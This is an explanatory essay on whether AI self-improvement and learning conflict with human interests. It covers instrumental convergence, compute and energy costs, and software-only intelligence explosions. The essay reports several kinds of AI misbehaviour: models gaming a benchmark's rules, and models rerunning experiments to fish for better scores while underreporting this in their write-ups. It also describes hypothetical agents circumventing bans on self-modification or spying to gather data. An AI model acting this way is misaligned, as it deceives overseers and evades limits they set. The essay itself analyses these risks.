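# Do AI self-improvement and information gathering conflict with human interests?

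## Why are self-improvement and learning thought to be harmless?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims would pursue many of the same intermediate objectives, because some things help with almost any aim. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) usually list staying in operation, acquiring resources, becoming smarter and learning more. The thesis is important to arguments that advanced AI could endanger people, because it allows people to predict something about a machine's behaviour without knowing its final aim. Most of the worry is about shutdown and resources, since a machine that resists shutdown or takes things people need clearly conflicts with their interests. A machine that becomes smarter or learns something seems to take nothing from anybody, but whether it does depends on what self-improvement and learning use up and where the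 information comes from.

### Final goals and the subgoals that serve them

An agent, as the term is used here, is anything that chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal, whatever its internal design. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental subgoal is something it pursues because it helps with the final goal. For example, someone who wants to see a sister abroad also wants a plane ticket, but stops wanting it if the sister comes to visit instead.

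The computer scientist Steve Omohundro worked out the consequences in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, is a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that. A more efficient algorithm would win more games, so it also has a reason to rewrite its own code, and more computers would help too. Nobody programmed these aims into it. Omohundro called them "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

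Omohundro's list begins with the claim that goal-seeking systems will model their own operation and try to improve themselves. They will also clarify their goals, act more and more like the rational agents of economics, guard their goals against alteration, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro explained in the lecture that self-improvement is especially attractive because a better algorithm or a faster rate of learning raises performance at every later moment.

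Four years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard statement. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, held that some objectives raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. (He disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. People have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, and hardly anyone has a drive to do it.) Bostrom discussed five such objectives:

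- self-preservation;
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present final goals;
- cognitive enhancement, or becoming more rational and intelligent;
- technological perfection, or finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into what one values;
- resource acquisition.

Bostrom treats learning under cognitive enhancement and gives it no entry of its own. Self-improvement falls under several entries. An agent can improve its cognitive ability with better methods, more computation or better hardware. Better methods belong under cognitive enhancement and technological perfection, but an agent that gets smarter by running on more chips is also acquiring resources.

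Philosophers dispute how far real agents would pursue self-improvement and learning. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes between a subgoal being useful, an agent pursuing it, and an agent pursuing it to the point of catastrophe. Dmitri Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* concludes that an agent with randomly selected desires has at most a 50% chance of choosing what promotes its own cognitive enhancement.

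### What a piece of information is worth

Bostrom's case for cognitive enhancement is short. Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, and better decisions make an agent likelier to reach its final goals. For similar reasons, he adds, agents will value many kinds of information. A footnote supplies the measure that decision theorists use. The value of information is the difference between what an agent can expect if it decides after learning something and what it can expect if it decides without learning it:

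VOI(X) = E[ max_a E(U | a, X) ] − max_a E(U | a)

X is what the agent might learn, a is any action it can take, U is the payoff, E is a probability-weighted average, and max_a selects the action with the highest expected payoff. The agent chooses after learning X in the first term and without knowing X in the second.

Suppose an agent must pick one of two boxes. One holds 100 and the other is empty, and either is equally likely to hold the money. An agent that guesses can expect 50, while one that knows where the money is gets 100, so perfect information is worth 50. Following a tip that is right four times out of five raises the expected payoff from 50 to 80, so the tip is worth 30. A tip that is right half the time is worth nothing, and so is any fact that could not change the agent's choice.

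In this model information never has negative value, because an agent that learns something unhelpful can ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. Bostrom points out that this result rests on the idealised assumptions that the agent values knowledge only as a means and that other agents cannot tell what it knows. If they can tell, ignorance can benefit the agent. For example, a robber has little reason to threaten a guard who is known not to have the combination to the safe.

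The formula also leaves out the resources that learning uses up. In the example, an agent that had to pay 60 to find out which box held the money would do better to guess. Bostrom points out that knowledge and intelligence take time and effort to acquire, and storage and processing to keep, so an agent may prefer to have less of both. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He also sees no general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency in its beliefs. A clever bookmaker could exploit incoherent beliefs by arranging bets that lose the agent money whatever happens, but an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker loses little by keeping them.

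The one large exception, Bostrom argues, is an agent whose goals have no natural limit and which is in a position to become the first superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human one). Such an agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly, because extra intelligence could let it shape the whole future to its liking. In other cases, he thinks agents want knowledge that helps them, as long as the benefit justifies the effort and resources needed to get it.

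### Goods that run out and goods that do not

The idea that learning harms nobody is appealing mostly because people can use knowledge without leaving less of it for others. Paul Samuelson described goods with this property in a 1954 paper on public spending, and economists now call them non-rival. For example, every carpenter in the world can use Pythagoras's theorem on the same morning. Computer chips and electricity, however, are rival. A chip working on one party's calculation is unavailable for another's until it finishes, and a kilowatt-hour of electricity is gone once someone uses it.

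In 1990 Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth on the same distinction. A firm that develops a better manufacturing process can use it in one factory or a thousand without inventing it again, though each factory needs its own machines and workers. Romer distinguished rivalry from excludability. A good is excludable if its holder can stop others from using it. Rivalry is a property of the good itself, while excludability depends on locks, laws and secrecy. A chip in a guarded building is both rival and excludable, while a published theorem is neither. An unpublished recipe or a patient's medical record is non-rival but excludable. Any number of people could read it at once, but the holder has reasons not to let them.

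### The argument for harmlessness

These pieces fit together into an argument. Stated so as to give it the best chance, it goes like this:

1. An agent's pursuit of a subgoal conflicts with people's interests only if it leaves them with less of something that matters to them, or does something to them that they have reason to object to.
2. What an agent gains from self-improvement is a better way of thinking, and what it gains from information gathering is knowledge.
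3. Ways of thinking and knowledge are non-rival, so the agent's having them leaves everyone else with as much as before.
4. An agent can get them by calculating, reading, observing and experimenting, which use up little that people need and do nothing to anyone.
5. So an agent that pursues self-improvement and information gathering, and does nothing further, leaves people untouched.

The words "and does nothing further" are important because they let a defender of the argument accept that a smarter agent with bad aims is more dangerous than a stupid one. Similarly, studying locks is not burglary, even if it can make someone a better burglar. On this view, the harm comes from the agent's final goal, or from its pursuit of resources and its own survival. It is legitimate to separate self-improvement and learning from these other pursuits. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) observe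 in *Artificial Intelligence* that the subgoals on the usual lists are a mixed group, and that what is true of one need not be true of the others.

The fourth premise has some support, because some self-improvement reduces an agent's need for material resources. Bostrom gives the example of more efficient algorithms, which let a program think faster on the hardware it already has. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro notes that an efficiency gain takes resources once, when the agent discovers and implements it, but brings benefits for as long as the system lasts. He also expects such agents to look for new ways of using existing resources, such as solar and fusion energy, and considers this a point in their favour. If an agent shares what it finds, people can use it too, and a better algorithm is no less useful to them because the agent also uses it.

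It is hard to find anyone who defends all five steps in print, but the science journalist Andréa Morris comes fairly close. Morris (2025) argues in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* that an AI left free to improve itself would tend towards coexistence with people, and that hostility would come from the human habit of zero-sum competition, which its makers build into it. This argument covers where self-improvement leads but not what it uses up along the way.

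Elon Musk has made a similar-sounding argument, but his is about curiosity as a final goal, while the harmlessness claim is about learning as a means. In remarks that Fortune (2023) reported, he called a "maximally curious" AI probably the safest kind, arguing that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, which argues against him, quotes the related claim that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. An agent that learns only in order to do something else has no reason to find people interesting, and it loses its reason to learn once learning no longer helps it reach its goal.

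More often, the claim is a natural reading of other accounts of how AI could harm people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, names self-preservation, power-seeking and self-improvement as subgoals that would help with almost any goal. Its explanation of why these subgoals could set machines against people mentions only that people may threaten an AI's survival or its acquisition of resources. Similarly, Bostrom concludes that an imaginary machine that calculates the digits of pi would infringe on human interests by acquiring physical resources without limit and by removing threats to itself. Both works list self-improvement as a subgoal but leave it out of their explanation of the harm, so a reader could easily infer that it is harmless.

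That inference goes further than the texts do. Leaving self-improvement out of a one-sentence explanation doesn't imply that it is safe, and some writers count it among the dangers. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) lists it with resource acquisition and self-preservation among the subgoals that safety researchers consider dangerous. The harmlessness claim is therefore better understood as a tempting inference than as a school of thought. It is still worth testing because its third premise, about knowledge, is true, which makes it easy to overlook what the fourth assumes.

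### Where the argument may fail

The fourth premise makes two assumptions, and each could be false while everything else in the argument stands.

One reason they are thought harmless is that getting smarter uses up little that people need. Anyone can use the results of research without leaving less for others, but the research itself may take resources that others need. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, once imagined a program that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then open, and takes over all the resources of the Earth to build the supercomputers it needs. Everyone could use the proof, but people might not survive the takeover. The literature also has milder cases. Omohundro's chess robot needs computers to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors. Bales and colleagues describe an AI whose goal is to prove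 theorems, and which would want money to hire research assistants or pay for computing infrastructure. While those assistants and computers worked for the AI, they would be unavailable to others. The claim of harmlessness looks strong when self-improvement means better methods, but when it means more computation or better hardware, the claim depends on how much the agent wants and how much is available.

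The other assumption is that the agent does nothing to anyone in order to learn. Omohundro expects systems to acquire information "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors". A voluntary trade normally leaves both sides better off, and a better thermometer in the open sea bothers no one. But spying and breaking in can harm people even though information is non-rival, meaning that its owner still has it after someone copies it. A thief who copies a medical record takes away the patient's privacy, and a firm that copies a competitor's secret recipe takes away the competitor's advantage of being the only one that can make the dish.

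The value-of-information formula counts only the agent's own payoffs, so an agent might do such things without any ill will. In the two-box example, suppose the answer lies in somebody's private file, which the agent can open at a cost of 5. Opening it brings the agent a net gain of 45, however much the file's owner loses. Economists call the owner's loss an external cost because it falls on someone other than the party making the decision, who leaves it out of the calculation. An agent whose final goal gave weight to the owner's privacy would count that loss, but having an instrumental subgoal doesn't guarantee that an agent has such a final goal.

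### What counts as a conflict

Using a rival good, even the electricity to boil a kettle, leaves less of it for others. If that alone counted as a conflict of interests, the claim that self-improvement and learning are harmless would be false for a trivial reason, so the test should count only losses above some threshold.

The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Bruce Rushing (2023) argue in *Robustness and Resource Control* that talk of "power-seeking" AI conflates several kinds of power. Resource control power is the ability to allocate, withhold and generally control resources that are valuable to humanity. These resources include oxygen, money, lithium and the ability to direct what other agents decide. An agent has goal robust power when it is well placed to reach its goal however events turn out. If two travellers take the bus to the airport, the one with money for a taxi has more of this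 power, because a breakdown will not make that traveller miss the flight. An agent has goal agnostic power when an observer would expect it to get what it wants, even though the observer does not know what that is.

Levinstein and Rushing consider only resources that matter to humanity, and this restriction provides a threshold for what counts as a conflict. They write that control of one of Jupiter's moons might be crucial to some agent's plans but would not decide humanity's fate the way control of all the iron on Earth would. They have catastrophe in mind, but the same test works at a smaller scale. An agent's self-improvement or learning conflicts with people's interests when it makes something they need or value noticeably harder for them to get, or takes decisions away from them. Raising a town's electricity prices is therefore a minor conflict, while computing on a distant asteroid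 harms nobody, even if it consumes a lot of rock.

The distinction between kinds of power also gives the harmlessness claim its best support. Self-improvement and learning are clear examples of gaining goal robust power. Levinstein and Rushing use the example of a computer science degree, which puts its holder in a good position for a job in technology even if particular employers go bankrupt. They think an AI with goals would predictably seek this kind of power, but they find it much less clear that it would seek control of the resources people depend on. Their version of the pi-calculating machine might seize silicon production and chip factories, or it might decide that maintaining an economy that can make and keep improving chips is more dependable. They don't take a position on which is more likely in general. Their personal estimate is that there is about a 25% chance that an advanced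 AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

A borderline case arises if people forbid a machine to modify itself, for instance by denying it access to its own code. Omohundro predicted in his lecture that an agent with something to gain from the change would treat the barrier as another problem to solve, perhaps by building other agents to run the modified computations for it. It could do this without taking anyone's hardware or private information. By the test above, this is still a conflict, because people who set such a limit have an interest in its holding, and an agent that gets around it has taken a decision out of their hands. That is true even if, as a defender of the harmlessness claim could say, the prohibition created the conflict.

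Any of these conflicts can arise even when the agent and the people around it want compatible things. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), AI risk researcher Katja Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Everything could be a red cube, but painting and cutting both take energy, and if either project might fail for lack of it, the two people are probably still in conflict. Similarly, an AI that wants to understand the world and people who want to heat their homes have compatible goals, but both need energy. They can ignore each other while energy is plentiful, and how long that lasts depends on how much the AI's learning uses.

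## How much computing power and energy does self-improvement need?

An AI could become more capable by finding better algorithms, thinking for longer, training further, running more copies of itself or moving to better chips. These routes require vastly different amounts of computing power and energy. An AI can find a small algorithmic improvement using one chip, while the largest training runs use as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes do in a year. The harmlessness claim therefore depends on which routes are open to an AI, and above all on how much more capable it could become through better software alone.

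### What each route uses up

Better algorithms fit the claim best, because many people can use them at once and they reduce the resources needed for later work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 algorithmic progress had cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. AI systems now find some of these improvements themselves. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries shortened the training of large language models by 1%.

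A test described in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* needed very little hardware. Three models tried to reduce the time that a small image-recognition network takes to reach 94% accuracy on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The record was 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on it, but Claude Fable 5 did. (It also led the field in gaming the rules of the test.)

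A language model often gives a better answer when it produces more intermediate reasoning first. This requires no new discovery or retraining, but the extra computation recurs with every question.

Further training takes a lot of compute at one time, and AI has begun to handle parts of that job, including the choice of hardware. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a loosely specified prompt to carry out Luna's post-training, the stage that follows a model's general training. Sol had to find the right settings, choose suitable GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing), launch the training and check that it was running.

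Copying a program costs almost nothing, but each copy needs chips to run on. Whitfill and Wu write the number of AI researchers a firm can run as AK/c, where A is the efficiency of its algorithms, K is its compute for running models, and c is the compute one researcher needs at the starting level of efficiency. Doubling either A or K doubles the number of copies, but progress may not double, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a "stepping-on-toes" term to account for this.

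Better chips perform more operations per joule of energy, but a new design has no effect until a factory makes it. Improving chips is therefore the slowest route and the one most dependent on physical resources. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, predicts that investors will expand hardware about tenfold at a time, checking the returns after each step, instead of paying for a thousandfold expansion at once. It also predicts that each step will take longer as the projects get bigger.

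### From operations to household-years

Converting a training run into electricity takes one formula:

energy = operations / operations per joule

Epoch AI put the training of Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of that period, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they reach 40% of the maximum, or 4 × 10^14. An H100 draws 700 watts, and its share of the server, network and cooling roughly doubles that to 1,400 watts, which is 1,400 joules per second. Then:

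- operations per joule = 4 × 10^14 / 1,400 ≈ 2.86 × 10^11
- energy = 5 × 10^26 / (2.86 × 10^11) ≈ 1.75 × 10^15 joules
- in kilowatt-hours (3.6 million joules each) ≈ 486 million
- at about 10,500 kilowatt-hours per American household per year ≈ 46,000 household-years

The assumptions about utilisation and overhead are rough, so the true figure could be half or twice as large. Newer runs are probably larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though they note that data on models since 2024 is scarce. Nvidia's later B200 chip performs about 60% more operations per joule, so a run on it ten times the size of Grok 4's would use about six times the energy, or nearly 300,000 household-years.

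The final training run is also the smaller part of the total compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that such runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape any released model. They report similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of models. If the same ratio held for Grok 4, the experiments and the final run together would come to about 460,000 household-years. Self-improvement done the way companies now improve their models would therefore use substantial amounts of rival goods.

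### The case for improvement by software alone

Future AI systems may be able to improve themselves without more hardware. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Suppose these systems find an improvement that halves the compute each of them needs. The same chips can then run twice as many of them, and the larger workforce looks for the next improvement. If this loop ran far enough, AI could become vastly more capable without taking chips from anyone, which would support the harmlessness claim.

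Ideas also tend to get harder to find, so the loop could slow down instead. Whether it does depends on how many times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above one and fades if it is below one. At two, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before, while at one half it takes twice as long.

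Measured values are too close to that line to settle the question. In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which gives a return of exactly one. But they list estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending partly on the scale of the models and on whether one counts only the initial training or every stage of development. Because their research inputs include compute as well as people, a return of one also doesn't show what people, or AI systems in their place, could achieve if compute stayed fixed.

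*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the same complaint about existing estimates in general. Compute and software advanced together over the period the estimates cover, so some gains credited to software may have depended on the extra compute. The paper also describes a possible error in the opposite direction. The usual models count researchers, but an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If AI systems become better thinkers as well as more numerous, research effort could grow faster than the number of researchers.

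*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this difference in its model. An efficiency gain gives more AI research per unit of compute, while a capability gain lets AI take over tasks that only people could do before. But the paper explicitly leaves out the main objection to the argument, which is that a shortage of compute for experiments or training could stop the process.

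### The objection that research needs experiments

Researchers often can't tell whether a new training method works just by thinking about it. They have to train a model with it, which takes chips. If AI systems produced ideas a thousand times faster on the same hardware, most of those ideas would have to wait to be tested.

A team at the University of Chicago's XLab looked for evidence in the history of the field and ran some small tests. It reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest algorithmic advances could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions, and took a lot of compute to develop and validate. In the LessWrong discussion of the piece, one commenter agrees that compute is a key input but argues that careful science could, in principle, predict a large gain at full scale from experiments that show little or no gain at small scale. According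 to the same discussion, the final runs in the papers at issue used around 10^19 operations. At the rate assumed above, one H100 would take about seven hours to do that many, so some historic advances that needed a lot of compute at the time would need very little now.

A related difficulty is that some algorithms help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for initial training improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further has no effect. A less discouraging explanation they suggest for the pattern is that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they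 expected to have more compute each year, and might have found other kinds if the supply had been fixed.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that many earlier analyses underestimated the speed of software progress but also ignored innovations that depend on scale. Faster progress makes a software explosion look more likely than those analyses implied, while the dependence on scale makes it look less likely. Epoch AI leaves the net effect open.

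### How far research effort can replace compute

The disagreement comes down to how easily research effort can stand in for compute. Economists describe this with a production function, and a common one is:

Y = [aK^r + (1−a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, K is compute for experiments, L is research effort, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The exponent r determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−r), expresses this on a more convenient scale.

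If a = 0.5, r = −1 and K = L = 1, the elasticity is 0.5 and the function simplifies to Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L), so output starts at 1. As research effort grows without limit while K stays at 1, 0.5/L approaches 0 and Y approaches 1/0.5 = 2. Infinitely many researchers could only double output, because they would share the same fixed supply of chips. If r = 0.5 instead, the elasticity is 2 and output has no upper limit as research effort grows.

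| Research effort (compute fixed at 1) | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 266 |
| No limit | 2 | No limit |

An elasticity below 1 always puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling can be very high. With a = 0.5, it is 2^(1/|r|) times the compute available. Output can therefore rise 5.7-fold at r = −0.4 (an elasticity of about 0.7) and 1,024-fold at r = −0.1 (an elasticity of about 0.9). A 1,024-fold rise would be transformative even if progress then stopped. A critic of software-only improvement therefore has to show that compute and effort are strong complements, not just that they are complements.

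In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson similarly argues that low estimates of how easily effort replaces capital in other fields are a poor guide to AI research, where effort can probably replace compute more easily. A comment on the Alignment Forum copy tries to test the low estimates against the past. The commenter thinks that adding researchers three or four years earlier, when AI companies had about a hundredth of the compute, would still have produced serious returns. If so, and if effort and compute are hard to substitute for each other, the hundredfold growth in compute since then should have left plenty of room for more effort to be useful now. This is a reasonable check, though it relies on a guess about what extra researchers would have done.

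Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time, and if firms responded by shifting heavily towards compute, then compute must be a good substitute for researchers. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1.

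They then changed one assumption. Useful experiments may have to grow as models do, so the relevant input might be the number of experiments a firm can run at nearly the size of its largest model. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra research effort achieves nothing without more experiments.

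Which of these numbers is right matters a great deal for software-only improvement. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, explosive growth requires each advance to make the next so much easier that even a fixed human workforce would produce such growth on its own. They find this implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, growth could become explosive under weaker conditions that earlier researchers considered possible.

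The data can't settle which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every firm in every year. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". The later finding that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went on experiments makes the assumption look worse, although the two figures may be based on different divisions between research and training. The first estimate is also in doubt, because adding training compute to the calculation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right input.

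No later estimate has replaced these. Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and propose that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Meanwhile, they test for self-sustaining acceleration by estimating how much research productivity rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On their calibration, progress would sustain itself if each point added at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point over those 16 points (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably further below the threshold, but they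 also think this gain is rising.

### How good AI systems are at choosing experiments

A researcher who picks the right experiment uses less compute than one who tries everything, and this is the most direct way intelligence can replace hardware. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill with eight open-ended tasks drawn from AI research, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The AI under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, which is the same for every AI tested, runs them. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computation on one H100, or after 120 hours in total.

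Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models six times on each task and recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt served as the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it reached comparable results with less than half the compute. The multiplier of leading models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

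These numbers support the harmlessness claim. By the conversion above, a full attempt uses about 56 kilowatt-hours, or two days of an American household's electricity, and a better researcher needs less electricity to reach the same point. Forcing the older Claude Opus 5.0 to keep reasoning between experiments also raised its multiplier by an estimated 38% and its total cost by 53%, although the confidence interval for the multiplier includes no gain.

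Models are reaching experts' scores sooner, but the quality of their final results, regardless of compute, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. One possible explanation is that a fixed supply of experiments limits what a good researcher can achieve. The tasks also suit AI unusually well, because they give clear scores quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a wholly new component, but the experts didn't produce one either, so this reflects the tasks as much as the models.

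When Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, the probability that better choice of experiments alone would set off a runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that gains measured on one chip carry over to frontier research, where companies run far larger experiments in parallel. People who worry about compute bottlenecks doubt that assumption.

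*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test with a less impressive result, in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training technique. Their techniques were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method by which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper about this method and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the compute of a TasteVal attempt. On H100s, that would use about 40% of a household's yearly electricity.

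Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol's method gave 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for that. Both models spent some of their compute repeating nearly identical runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described these runs in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up. Newer models did better but still fell short, even though they had probably learned about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, and Fable 5.1 tried the same but gave up after disappointing experiments.

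More compute alone would probably not have made these attempts succeed, since both models used part of their compute on reruns that could not improve their methods. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies, and adds that agents do make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Open-ended research seems to be limited more by judgment than by compute. If judgment keeps improving as fast as TasteVal suggests, compute may soon become the limit instead. The software-only case is therefore strongest for the near future, while AI systems still waste much of their compute, and more doubtful after that.

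### Whether efficiency lowers total compute use

Even if software improvement saves compute on each task, total use may still go up. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that Britain had burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found new uses for cheaper steam power. If a better algorithm cuts the compute for an AI task to a third, total compute grows whenever the number of tasks more than triples. Running twice as many tasks would lower total compute by a third, while running five times as many would raise it by two thirds.

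Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that better algorithms are more likely to raise spending on compute than to reduce it, both in real terms and as a share of the economy. It was responding to a prediction many people made after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models, that cheaper training would reduce demand for advanced chips.

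Estimates so far suggest that compute use has risen even as AI has become more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency for initial training triples each year and that the world's stock of AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold. Together, these imply that the amount of AI work the world could do has grown about tenfold a year. Efficiency gains would offset only a threefold increase in work, so any growth beyond that raises compute use. Electricity use has grown more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more operations per joule.

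Efficiency may not have caused all of that growth. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but much of the money they spend comes from outside investors, who are betting on future products as well as responding to present costs. The figures show that large efficiency gains haven't reduced total compute use, but not how much compute companies would have bought without those gains.

Evidence from AI research makes the Jevons effect more plausible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, as the models became better at research. In TasteVal, 21% of GPT-5's attempts still improved their result after 30 hours of chip time, compared with 43% for the later Fable 5.1. A better AI researcher can reach a given result with less compute, but it can also do more with the compute that is left.

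The production function gives a general reason to expect this. At an elasticity of 0.5, with both inputs at 1, a small addition to compute raises output by 0.5 per unit added. With unlimited research effort, it raises output by 2 per unit. The effect remains when research effort and compute can substitute for each other more easily. At an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold increase in research effort raises the value of additional compute from 0.5 to 2.75 per unit. An AI that improved its own software would therefore need fewer chips for a given piece of research but would gain more from each additional chip. Whether it acquired more chips would depend on their price and on how much more research its final goal required.

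## Does AI's demand for chips and electricity leave less for everyone else?

AI companies buy chips and electricity in the same markets as everyone else. When they buy more, prices rise and some other customers buy less, though supplies seldom run out. How far prices rise depends mostly on how quickly suppliers can produce more, and so far the effects have been very different for chips and electricity. Memory chips became so expensive in 2026 that manufacturers began to stop making cheap phones. American data centres have raised wholesale electricity prices, but their effect on household bills is so small that economists disagree about whether it is an increase.

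### How new demand raises prices

Suppose a new buyer enters a market and wants an amount equal to 5% of existing sales. Either suppliers produce more or existing buyers use less, and a higher price brings about some of each. Economists measure these responses as elasticities. At a supply elasticity of 0.2, a 1% rise in price makes suppliers produce 0.2% more. At a demand elasticity of 0.1, it makes existing buyers use 0.1% less. The price has to rise until the two responses together free up the 5%, which gives:

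price rise = 5% / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

If supply elasticity is 0.2 and demand elasticity is 0.1, the price rises by about 17%, suppliers produce 3.3% more, and existing buyers buy 1.7% less. Over several years, both elasticities are larger because suppliers can build factories or power plants, and buyers can insulate their houses or replace old machines. If supply elasticity is 2 and demand elasticity is 0.5, the price rises by only 2% and existing buyers buy 1% less.

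| Situation | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Price rise | Extra supply | Cut in existing buyers' use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply cannot grow | 0 | 0.1 | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Short run | 0.2 | 0.1 | 17% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Long run | 2 | 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 1% |

(The formula is accurate only for small changes, so the 50% is a rough guide.)

The numbers are illustrative, but the short-run demand elasticity is realistic for electricity. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) cites 0.1 as the central estimate for American customers.

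Until supply catches up, the added demand raises prices much more than it reduces what existing buyers use. In the short-run case, they use 1.7% less than before but spend about 15% more in total, so their loss is mostly money. Much of the extra money goes to suppliers who were already producing and whose costs may not have changed. The 1.7% is an average, so it could mean that everyone uses slightly less or that one buyer in sixty goes without.

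### Memory chips and cheap phones

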